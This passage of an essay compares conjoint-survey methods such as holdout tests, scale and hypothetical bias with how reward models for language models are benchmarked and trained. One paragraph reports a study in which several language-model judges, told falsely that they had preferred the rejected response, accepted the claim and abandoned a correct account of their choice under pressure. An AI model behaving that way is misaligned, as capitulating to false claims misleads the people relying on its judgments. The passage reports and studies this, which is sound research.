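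Simulated answers can also make estimates worse. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, combined 50 people's answers about COVID-19 vaccines with growing numbers of AI-generated ones. The error in the estimated part-worths did not disappear as they added AI answers, and with most language models it grew. This happens because each added AI answer moves the estimate closer to the AI's average answer, which can differ from people's. Suppose people choose vaccine A 50 percent of the time and the AI chooses it 70 percent of the time. Pooling 50 human answers with 950 AI answers then gives an estimate of 69 percent.

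Wang and colleagues avoid this by collecting human and AI answers to some of the same questions. They use these answers to learn how likely a person is to choose each option, given the AI's answer and the options' attributes. They then replace the AI's answers to all the other questions with these corrected probabilities. In the vaccine study, the method reached the same accuracy with 25 to 80 percent less human data.

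AI-generated preference labels for reward models raise the same problem. With a million of them, developers can estimate the labeling model's preferences very precisely, including any excessive bias toward length or polish. The labels may also hide disagreement between people, since simulated users are too similar to one another. Developers could correct for this as Wang and colleagues did, by having people label a sample of the same comparisons. That sample would need to include the kinds of answers the policy will later produce, because otherwise the correction is itself an extrapolation.

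## Holdout tests: what predicting unseen questions shows

The 65.8 percent accuracy on PRISM conversations came from a holdout test, which scores a model's predictions on data not used to fit it. Conjoint researchers have long relied on these tests, and developers run them on nearly every reward model, because they require neither sales data nor a trained policy. What a holdout test shows depends on which data the analyst leaves out and how the predictions are scored.

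### Building and scoring holdout tasks

In a conjoint survey, a holdout task looks like any other question. Orme (2015), in *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, advises against questions with an obvious best option. He also advises against equally attractive options, because even a simulator with random predictions would get their shares right. With three options, choice shares of about 50, 30 and 20 percent work well. The task's position matters too, because people's first few answers are the noisiest and depend more on brand, while later ones depend more on price.

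Several options in a holdout task should share important attribute levels. Suppose a respondent will only carry a Visa card, and every question offers exactly one Visa card. A model that has learned this preference will predict all of the respondent's holdout answers, but the test doesn't show whether the model can predict how they would choose between two Visa cards, which is the choice they face at a bank.

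The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of answers in which the respondent picked the option with the highest predicted utility. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses is a hit rate with two options. Another common score is the average difference between predicted and actual choice shares. These two scores can conflict. Suppose the true shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a logit model with one set of part-worths for everyone has the right relative utilities but possibly the wrong scale.

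| Scale in the model | Predicted shares | Hit rate | Average error in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true scale | 42%, 32%, 26% | 50% | 5.6 points |
| True scale | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Double the true scale | 66%, 24%, 11% | 50% | 10.5 points |

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change which option comes first, so the hit rate cannot reveal an error in scale, but errors in the predicted shares can. Sawtooth Software's *Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Analysis Studies*, a manual page from a company that sells conjoint software, recommends reducing the scale if the most popular options get fewer choices than predicted, and increasing it if the predicted shares are more even than the actual ones.

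Sawtooth's software includes two holdout tasks by default. Orme says that two are probably only enough to reveal a major mistake in the data or the analysis. He cites work by Keith Chrzan and suggests about five tasks to tell apart two models that differ moderately or greatly, and perhaps 15 or more if the differences are small. Adding respondents doesn't make up for having too few tasks, because a model may happen to suit one question and not another. Suppose the difference between two models' errors varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average difference over five tasks then has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect an advantage of 3 points but not one of 1.5. With 15 tasks, the standard error is 0.8.

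### The ceiling from repeated questions

No model can predict every answer from people who contradict themselves. To measure how often people do this, researchers repeat a holdout task with the options in a different order, so that someone who always clicks on the left does not look consistent. Orme gives the example of a model that predicts only 50 percent of holdout choices. If people repeat only 50 percent of their own answers, he says, the model may be doing about as well as it could.

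The ceiling is actually somewhat higher than the repeat rate. Suppose someone picks one of three options two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. The probability that two independent answers agree is

(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2

A model that always predicts the favorite is right 67 percent of the time. Clayton and colleagues found that people gave the same answer to a repeated question 77 percent of the time. With two options, that implies an error rate of about 13 percent, so a model that knew everyone's settled preference would be right 87 percent of the time. A model that is right 77 percent of the time can therefore still improve.

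### Leaving out questions, people or regions

Most holdout tests test a model on withheld answers from the same respondents whose other answers were used to fit it, in the same survey and about the same attribute levels. This makes prediction easier than it will be for a new customer. A model with separate part-worths for each person can fit its own respondents very well but predict other people's choices less accurately.

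To test predictions for new people, the analyst has to leave out all of a person's answers. Orme describes an inexpensive way to do this with 600 respondents who each answer 12 questions. Three of each person's questions are holdouts, and each of four groups of 150 people gets a different three, for 12 holdout questions in total. The analyst estimates the model on three groups, predicts the holdout answers of the fourth, and repeats this for each group. All the answers can then go into the final estimates, so the client doesn't pay for data used only as a check.

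Neither test covers new regions of the attribute space. In the earlier example with a battery, a charger and a gold finish, the additive model fitted all four phones in the survey and mispredicted the other four. It would have scored perfectly on holdout questions about the same four phones. To test how well the model extrapolates, an analyst has to hold out a whole region, such as every phone over $700, and predict choices there.

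| Left out | Conjoint example | Reward-model example | Extrapolation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Another choice by the same respondents | A random tenth of the comparisons | New questions of the same kind |
| People | 150 of the 600 respondents | Every comparison by some annotators | New people |
| Regions | Every phone above $700 | Every answer above 1,000 words | New levels or combinations |

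A reward model that does well on a random tenth of its comparisons has passed only the first of these tests.

### Why scale matters

An error in scale can ruin a forecast even if every relative value is right. In *Scale Matters*, Felix Eggers, John Hauser and Matthew Selove give the example of a company entering the smartwatch market. With the true part-worths, the entrant gets 12 percent of the market. Halving all the part-worths, including the one for price, raises its share to 27 percent, and doubling them lowers it to under 2 percent.

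These figures match the two-option logit formula when the entrant's watch has a utility 2 below its rival's:

| Part-worths | Utility gap | Entrant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 27% |
| True | 2 | 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 12% |
| Doubled | 4 | 1 / (1 + exp(4)) = 1.8% |

Buyers' willingness to pay for a feature is the same in all three rows. If a rectangular watch face adds as much utility as a $100 price cut, it still does after both utilities double. An analyst who looks only at willingness to pay, or at which watch each respondent likes best, will therefore miss the problem.

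A holdout task inside the survey may not reveal that the survey's scale is too high for the market either. The scale depends on how consistently people answer, and consistency can be easy when the products are short text descriptions. Someone who picks the cheapest watch on every screen will do so on the holdout screens too, so the predicted shares match the holdout shares. In a shop, the same person may look at the watches, hesitate and choose differently.

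### A smartwatch survey checked three weeks later

Eggers, Hauser and Selove ran eight studies to see how much a survey's design affects scale. They varied the instructions and the use of realistic images, videos and incentive alignment, which meant a real chance of receiving a watch that depended on the respondent's answers. They then compared the results with a later task that resembled a market. The published version, *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019), regroups the same respondents by whether they had realistic images and whether they had incentive alignment.

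The watches varied in case color, face, band and price. The 1,044 people in the final sample answered 16 questions for estimation and two internal holdouts. In each question, they picked one of three watches and said whether they would buy it. Some saw detailed images and could switch between views, while others saw text with simple pictures. Three weeks later, respondents chose from all 12 possible designs at random prices, or chose to buy nothing. The table gives the scale relative to the text-only survey without incentives.

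| Survey | Scale in the survey | Scale in the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentive | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Text, incentive | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Realistic images, no incentive | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Realistic images, incentive | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The cheapest survey, which used only text, had the highest scale, but its part-worths predicted the later choices worst. An analyst could easily have mistaken the high scale for a sign of careful answers. If one watch's utility is 2 higher than another's in the text-only survey, the model predicts that 88 percent of people will choose it, but only 67 percent with the scale from the later task. With realistic images and incentives, the same starting gap gives 85 percent with the survey's own scale and 77 percent with the later one. Images made more difference than incentives.

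Hit rates were a better guide to which survey to trust. The part-worths from the survey with images and incentives predicted 39 percent of the later choices, compared with 24 percent for the text-only survey without incentives and 7.7 percent for guessing. On each survey's own questions, the hit rates were 77 and 64 percent, respectively. Within-survey hit rates were therefore also higher for the better survey, but they did not show how far the scale would fall.

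Scale also affected which product a company should sell. Hauser and colleagues simulated two firms that each choose a silver or gold watch and then set prices. About two-thirds of respondents preferred silver. Suppose the first firm sells silver. At a scale of 0.8, buyers respond strongly to small price differences, so a second silver watch would start a price war. The second firm earns more with gold, with a relative profit of 81 compared with 73 for silver. At a scale of 0.4, price competition is weaker and silver earns more, 113 compared with 107 for gold. The best choice switches at a scale of about 0.6. The second firm would therefore choose gold based on the text-only survey's own scale, but silver based on that survey's scale in the later task. The researchers estimated that the wrong choice could cost over $100 million in a market of 11.9 million watches.

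The later task was still a survey about watches that had not been launched. It also offered 12 watches instead of three, which makes it harder to choose consistently, so some of the drop in scale may come from that difficulty rather than from the task's resemblance to a market. Still, the experiment shows that changing the task can change the scale by a factor of almost three, so a scale that fits one set of questions may not fit another.

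### How reward-model benchmarks work

Reward-model benchmarks are large holdout tests that many developers share. The original RewardBench, from 2024, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response and measures how often the reward model scores the better one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by using one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25 percent. It also uses mostly unpublished prompts from real users, none of which overlap with 20 common evaluations of trained language models. Shared prompts could have made the benchmark seem better at predicting results on those evaluations than it is.

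RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In one, a response has to obey an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Where possible, correctness depends on something checkable rather than on annotators' preferences, which removes much of the limit that inconsistent human answers put on measured accuracy. Another area also tests the size of score differences. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers, and the reward model loses points if the score gap between two correct answers is larger than the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

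Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the original. If people choose models by their scores on a public holdout set, it gradually stops testing how well those models handle unseen questions. The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall, with 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on following exact instructions.

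Newer benchmarks mostly cover kinds of response that the older ones left out. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Long-form RewardBench tests reward models on long documents and checks whether the position of an error affects the score, and other benchmarks cover mathematics and images. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when both responses are of about equal general quality.

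Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, point out that a correct ranking does not show whether the reward model relied on accuracy, brevity or something else. They trained small classifiers to predict six qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, from a reward model's internal numbers. On the easier version of this test, the best reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6 percent, but the ordinary chat model, with no reward training, reached 75.2 percent. The test therefore mainly shows what information the network contains, and a reward model may contain information about correctness without giving it much weight.

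### Diverse preferences

In most benchmarks, the same response counts as better for everybody. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark in which the best response depends on what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. For example, they paired a short, formal definition of armed robbery with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

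Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of 24 reward models, ranked the suitable response above an unsuitable one 70 percent of the time and above all three others 49 percent of the time. It had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, which also tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses. Many reward models seem to have learned to judge a response's general quality better than its fit with a particular user's request.

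The scoring rule accounts for part of the low scores. A language model that rated each response separately got only 44 percent of pairs right, which is worse than guessing, probably because Zhou and Li count equal ratings as mistakes. Language models also decided which response suited which prompt, and people checked only a 20 percent sample. Since every prompt states or implies the desired style, the benchmark tests sensitivity to instructions rather than whether a reward model can learn someone's tastes from earlier choices, which the PRISM studies tested.

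### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

A benchmark is useful to developers if reward models that score higher on it produce better policies. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard evaluations, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it rated highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected.

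For the second, they used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they were built on a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts than the ones used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

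Best-of-N sampling is similar to the benchmark task because both involve picking from a fixed set of responses. In PPO, the responses change as the policy learns, so the reward model has to score text that its earlier scores helped produce.

Other researchers have found similarly weak links for ordinary accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy on two benchmarks, the multilingual M-RewardBench and a new cultural one called CARE. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models and compared plain accuracy with a stricter score that also considers the model's written reasons. The table gives each correlation as the share of variation in results that the score explains.

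| Score | Use of the reward model | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 responses | 76% |
| M-RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | Under 10% |
| CARE | Reinforcement learning | Over 60% |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3, from *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 13% |
| Score including reasons, from *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 90% |

The low figure for plain accuracy in *R-Align* is weaker evidence against plain accuracy than it looks, because the models' accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, and differences that small can't explain much. The high figures also need caution, because each comes from the team that proposed the score, using policies and evaluations that the team chose. *Personalized RewardBench* and Huo and colleagues likewise report that their own benchmarks track training results well. A fairer comparison would have an outside group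 test all of these scores on the same policies.

### Why some ranking mistakes do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but a policy's training does not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of outputs. If the outputs have unrelated features, training changes the policy's internal score for output y at a rate of

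π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the current probability of the output, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward. An output gains when its reward is above average, and it gains faster if the policy already produces it often.

Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer (reward 0.5) 30 percent of the time, an excellent answer (reward 1) 1 percent of the time, and worthless answers (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's score rises at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, so the policy initially moves toward the mediocre answer 12 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near such an answer arbitrarily long.

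If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01. The mediocre answer's score starts to drop slightly, while the excellent answer's score still rises at about 0.01. The reward model is less accurate because it fails to rank the mediocre answer above the worthless ones, but this error keeps the policy from getting stuck.

Mistakes about outputs that the policy almost never writes have little effect either, at least for a while. The proof supports this less and less as training gets longer, because rare outputs can become common. A benchmark made from other models' responses may therefore consist mostly of comparisons that are irrelevant to a particular policy. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight mistakes by their expected harm. These usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but the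 correlation was sometimes still weak.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences, just as a hit rate doesn't measure scale. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work which found that equally accurate reward models can affect training differently when the scores they give a policy's responses differ in variance.

### Annotators who miss swapped answers

Holdout accuracy also depends on the labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page labeled the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants detected 9 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

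One participant was asked to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had previously found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

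The result is a good reason not to treat annotators' explanations as evidence of why they chose. It is weaker evidence that the choices are unstable, because participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. Someone can firmly prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and still forget a minute later which one it was. Repeating the comparison, as Clayton and colleagues did, measures stability more directly. Wu reports one figure closer to this, which is that participants agreed with the existing labels on the same dataset, Anthropic's HH, only 56 percent of the time.

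Language models used as judges had a related weakness. Wu calmly told 15 of them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the claim in 4 to 33 percent of cases. When Wu removed the judges' earlier reasoning from the conversation, four of the 15 became significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent. Under direct social pressure, the median judge among the 13 models with clean data gave up a correct account of its choice 91 percent of the time.

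### Corrupted labels and steady accuracy

Wu then trained reward models on HH data after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 10 percent reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller of two reward models, with 86 million parameters, was still above 61 percent accuracy with 30 percent of the labels reversed. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse responses halved with only 16 percent reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved with 33 percent reversed.

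The logit formula explains most of this. If a fraction c of labels is reversed at random, a response that should win with probability p wins in the data with probability

c + (1 − 2c)p

If 20 percent of preference labels are reversed at random, an 88 percent preference becomes 73 percent, and the utility gap that fits it falls from 2 to 1. The better response still wins more often, so with enough data the order stays the same. Random mistakes mainly reduce the scale of the utilities, which accuracy does not measure. With limited data, they also make the order less reliable. Wu found that 10 percent corruption reversed the reward model's preference in 11 percent of pairs.

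Wu also tested the corrupted reward models with best-of-N sampling. For 200 prompts, each model picked from up to 64 responses, and Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were reversed. At that point, accuracy had also fallen to chance, so an ordinary holdout test would have caught the problem. Every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, but this happens with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 32. With half the labels reversed, the model also tended to score longer responses higher, although its training labels contained no information about quality.

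Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real annotators are unlikely to get every close pair wrong, however, since even guessing would get about half of them right.

Conjoint analysts check scale by comparing predicted probabilities with held-out answers. With a reward model, this check would not reveal random reversals if the held-out labels contain the same mistakes, because the reduced scale would fit those labels well, just as the text-only survey's scale fitted its own questions. Developers would need some comparisons from annotators with more time, better information or a stake in the answer, much as Hauser and colleagues needed choices from outside the original survey.

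## Paired experiments: hypothetical choices against real ones

Someone who picks a $900 phone in a survey doesn't pay $900 or get a phone. To find out how much this matters, researchers run paired experiments. They ask two groups the same question about the same product, but only one group's answers have real consequences. If people are assigned to the groups at random, any systematic difference between the answers, called hypothetical bias, must come from those consequences.

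Many of these experiments measure willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would buy. Participants who had to pay the price they named would have a reason to name a low one, so researchers often use a lottery devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant states the most they would pay, and then the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. Participants therefore do best by stating what the item is worth to them. If a phone is worth $250 to someone, they might have to pay $280 for it if they state $300, and they might miss the chance to buy it for $220 if they state $200.

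The "real" choices in these comparisons are often only somewhat more realistic than the survey. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by realism. For a survey about driving routes, a more realistic benchmark could be a driving simulator with real tolls, and the most realistic would be phone-network data on where people drove. Haghani and colleagues counted 39 studies that used experimental choices with some consequences, but only seven that observed natural behavior without people's knowledge.

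### Binding choices in a restaurant

Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, ran a paired conjoint experiment in a Chinese restaurant, where diners chose among dinner specials. One group answered hypothetically, as in an ordinary survey. For each person in the other group, the researchers drew one of that person's choices at random and made it binding. Because any choice could be the one drawn, people in this group had a reason to answer all of them truthfully.

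The diners also chose from a separate menu, which served as the test of the predictions. Part-worths from the binding choices predicted 48 percent of those selections, compared with 26 percent for part-worths from the hypothetical choices. Binding choices also predicted better in a second study, with snacks.

Few later studies can have found such a large gain. *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) combined 134 results from 34 articles, with 12,980 participants, and found that incentive alignment raises the hit rate by 12 percent. Taken literally, this is a relative increase, which would turn a hit rate of 50 percent into 56. But researchers sometimes say "percent" when they mean percentage points, in which case the new rate would be 62. The restaurant gain was much larger on either reading, at 22 points, or 85 percent in relative terms.

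The benefit was larger for durable goods and services than for goods that people use up quickly, and it grew with the chance that a choice would be binding. The benefit was also larger in adaptive surveys, according to OVGU's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, an announcement from Schramm's university. *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* (2016) reports that incentive alignment also improved predictions outside the experiment, of who adopted a service after its launch.

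A company can't hand out a product it hasn't built, which limits the restaurant method. If at least one version exists, the analyst can use a respondent's choices to estimate what they would pay for it and enter that amount in the lottery. If several versions exist, the analyst can instead predict which one the respondent likes best and make that the reward, as *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes. This second method is easier to explain and doesn't require an estimate of how people value money. Schramm found that these indirect rewards work about as well as direct ones.

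### How much people overstate

Hit rates measure how well a survey predicts which option people pick. Economists have more often compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, and their estimates of the gap vary widely. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a much lower typical ratio of stated to real values, and Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an even lower one.

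| Meta-analysis | Studies | Goods | Stated value divided by real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | Public and private | About 3 (mean) |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | Public and private | 1.35 (median), 2.60 (mean) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | Private only | 1.21 (mean, calculated from logarithms) |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few very large ratios. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 10. Their mean is 3.0 and their median is 1.3. Averaging the logarithms and converting back, as Schmidt and Bijmolt did, gives 1.9. Murphy and colleagues' data are similarly skewed. The ten largest of their 83 ratios average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. Schmidt and Bijmolt also removed two outliers, with ratios of about eight and nine.

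The two analyses also include different studies. List and Gallet included questions about how much money people would accept to give something up. Murphy and colleagues point out that two of those results, both from a single study, were at least 17 times as large as the average of the others, and that this study had used different methods to measure the stated and the real values. They therefore left out all such questions, along with every comparison in which the method changed. List and Gallet also found that people overstate values more for public goods, such as a nature reserve, than for things they buy for themselves, but in Murphy and colleagues' analysis this difference depended on which other variables were in the model.

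An even older meta-analysis, by Richard Carson and others in 1996, found that surveys about public goods gave values 11 percent lower on average than estimates based on people's behavior, according to the web appendix to *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. Economists had inferred those estimates from evidence such as how far people travel to visit a park, rather than from cash payments, and such estimates have large errors of their own.

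For a consumer product, an overstatement of about a fifth is a better first guess than a factor of three. Large ratios are still a concern, because Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that researchers could use to predict which studies will produce them.

### Naming a price or making a choice

Many marketing researchers expect conjoint surveys to be more accurate than asking people to name a price, since shoppers usually choose among products rather than name prices. The two later meta-analyses disagree. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people made choices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias with indirect methods, mainly conjoint analysis. For an everyday product, their model predicts an overstatement of 9 percent if people name a price and 19 percent with an indirect method. For specialty goods, which people search hard for before buying, it predicts 28 and 40 percent.

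Neither result is conclusive for conjoint analysis. Murphy and colleagues grouped conjoint studies with referendums, yes-or-no questions and cards with a list of prices, so their result is not specific to conjoint analysis. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's comparison, 30 of the 115 ratios used an indirect method for the hypothetical value, but only nine used one for the real value. At least 21 of the 30 therefore compared an indirect survey with an auction, a lottery or another direct measurement. Some of the extra 10 points may come from the change of method rather than the lack of real consequences.

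Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest two reasons why conjoint surveys might actually overstate more. Respondents may make their first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it, so their answers look like stable preferences but don't reflect what the product is worth to them. They may also focus on which option is cheaper rather than on what each one costs. Both problems would be hard to detect from within the survey, much like the inflated scale of the text-only smartwatch survey.

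### When the bias changes the ranking

A forecaster who knew that everyone overstates by 21 percent could divide by 1.21. Whether such a simple correction is possible depends on which part of the utility changes when the choice is hypothetical.

Suppose phone A has recycled materials, worth 0.2 to buyers, and phone B has a bigger battery, worth 0.6. Buying neither phone has a utility of 0. The table shows what the logit model predicts if the survey distorts these values in different ways.

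| Effect of the survey | Prefer B to A | Buy either phone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% |
| Adds 1 to the utility of both phones | 60% | 89% |
| Doubles both utilities | 69% | 83% |
| Raises the value of recycled materials to 1.0 | 40% | 82% |

In the second row, people are too eager to buy but still compare the phones correctly. The third row shows the scale problem from the smartwatch study. In the last row, people want to appear responsible, and the survey ranks the wrong phone first. Someone who looked only at how many people say they would buy a phone could hardly tell the last two cases apart.

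Price makes even a uniform bias harmful. In conjoint analysis, a person's willingness to pay is the price at which buying is as good as not buying. If a phone's features have a utility of 1.5 and each extra dollar of price lowers utility by 0.005, that price is $300. If the respondent cares less about money they won't really spend, so that each dollar lowers utility by only 0.004, it rises to $375. Willingness to pay for every feature rises by the same 25 percent, so the features keep their ranking, but the ranking of products can change because their prices stay the same. Suppose a buyer values a basic phone at $300 and a better one at $500, and the phones cost $200 and $430. The basic phone is the better deal by $30. If the buyer overstates both values by 21 percent, the better phone appears to win by $12.

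The direction of the bias can also vary. Haghani and colleagues quote a transport study according to which surveys usually give a substantially lower value for saved travel time than real trips do. They therefore define hypothetical bias as a deviation in either direction. They also recommend comparing ratios such as willingness to pay, because differences in scale don't affect them.

Chatbot answers have no price, so a reward model would be unaffected if annotators overvalued every answer by the same factor. But users spend time reading answers and risk acting on mistakes in them. An annotator paid by the hour loses nothing by reading a long answer and is not harmed by a wrong one. If annotators give reading time and risk too little weight, their choices will favor answers that are longer and riskier than users want. That would change the trade-offs, as in the last row of the table.

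### Causes and remedies

Researchers have proposed several causes of hypothetical bias. People may put less thought into a choice that has no consequences. They may ignore their budget, or choose what makes them look good. They may answer strategically, for example by naming a low price because they suspect the company will use the survey to set prices. They may also not know how much they would like the product.

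The meta-analyses offer only indirect evidence about these causes. If tight budgets explained the bias, it should be larger for expensive products. Schmidt and Bijmolt's estimate implies that the ratio of stated to real value is about 10 percent higher for a $500 product than for a very cheap one, but the effect was only borderline significant. Giving participants money to spend did not significantly reduce the bias. The large bias for specialty goods fits the idea that people are unsure what complex or unfamiliar products are worth to them, but new products showed no more bias than established ones.

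Murphy and colleagues also found that the ratio grows with the amount people state. Part of this could be an artifact, since an answer that is too high by chance raises both the stated amount and the ratio. They caution that there is no accepted theory of hypothetical bias to guide the choice of variables. Students overstate more than other people in one of the two meta-analyses and less in the other.

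Making a choice binding deals with most of the proposed causes at once. For products that don't exist yet, researchers have to rely on weaker remedies:

- A "cheap talk" script tells respondents that people tend to overstate in surveys and asks them to answer as if they had to pay. Related methods remind them of their budget or ask them to swear an oath to be honest.
- A certainty correction asks people how sure they are and counts only confident buyers. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents say they would buy, and 40 of them rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10. The forecast is then 40. But the right cutoff might have been 7 or 9, and the analyst needs some real choices to find out.
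- A consequentiality script tells respondents that their answers will influence a real decision. This encourages effort but may also encourage strategy. People who believe that a survey decides whether a product gets made have a reason to exaggerate their interest.
- Indirect questioning asks what other people would choose, so that respondents have less reason to make themselves look good.

Murphy and colleagues compared results with and without corrections for hypothetical bias in nine studies that reported both. The mean ratio of stated to real value was 5.42 without a correction and 1.59 with one, and the medians were 2.66 and 1.18. The bias fell in all nine studies. However, these studies began with an unusually large bias, so the corrections had more to remove than they would in a typical survey. The comparison also combines several kinds of correction and doesn't show which works best.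 Haghani and colleagues conclude from a broader review that corrections generally reduce hypothetical bias, though to varying degrees, and recommend using at least one in every choice experiment.

A remedy that corrects the average may still leave the trade-offs wrong. If 60 people say they would buy but only 40 would, a certainty cutoff can produce the right total while counting the wrong 40 people. A cheap talk script that makes everyone more cautious about spending may not stop them from exaggerating how much they care about recycled materials.

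### Judging an answer without using it

An annotator who compares two answers usually doesn't need either one. They won't run the program, follow the diet or send the email. They may also be unable to tell which answer is correct, a problem that a diner choosing between two familiar dishes doesn't have.

A paired experiment could separate these two problems. One group would compare two programs by reading them, a second would run both before choosing, and a third would have to finish a task with the program they chose. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of checking, and comparing the last two would show the effect of consequences.

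Consumer research has a partial counterpart in studies that let participants inspect or try a product before valuing it. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected this to reduce hypothetical bias, but found no significant effect. Their estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a ratio about 7 percent lower to one about 11 percent higher. In the smartwatch study, however, realistic images improved predictions of later choices. Both results can hold, because trying a product can teach people which version they prefer without making them more careful with imaginary money.

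The smartwatch result is more relevant to annotation, since a reward model has to learn which answer is better, not what people would pay. Running a program also reveals more than trying on a watch, because a program can look fine and still fail. If the annotator didn't notice a mistake, correcting for overstatement can't make up for it.

### Putting a price on a better answer

Ordinary preference labels record which answer is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best model from such labels alone. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two developers can agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their labels would then be identical even though they prefer different models, so a method that learns only from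 the labels can't find the best model for both developers.

In one example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another improves the style of two other answers, with each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, even though its improvements are worth far less in total. Logit training doesn't reliably solve this problem. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone prefers one without a medical error, so the two corrections can look equally important.

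Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset, taking about 6 to 10 percent longer than with ordinary labeling. For some of the data, the annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. The researchers then trained a language model so that the difference in implied reward between two responses matched the stated amount, and compared this method with ordinary DPO, which used only which response was preferred.

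The annotators did not actually pay for better answers, and they earned about $15 an hour whatever amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal, but cite Murphy and colleagues for the view that hypothetical and real valuations are not very different. That view fits the median ratio of 1.35, but not the ten results that averaged 10.3.

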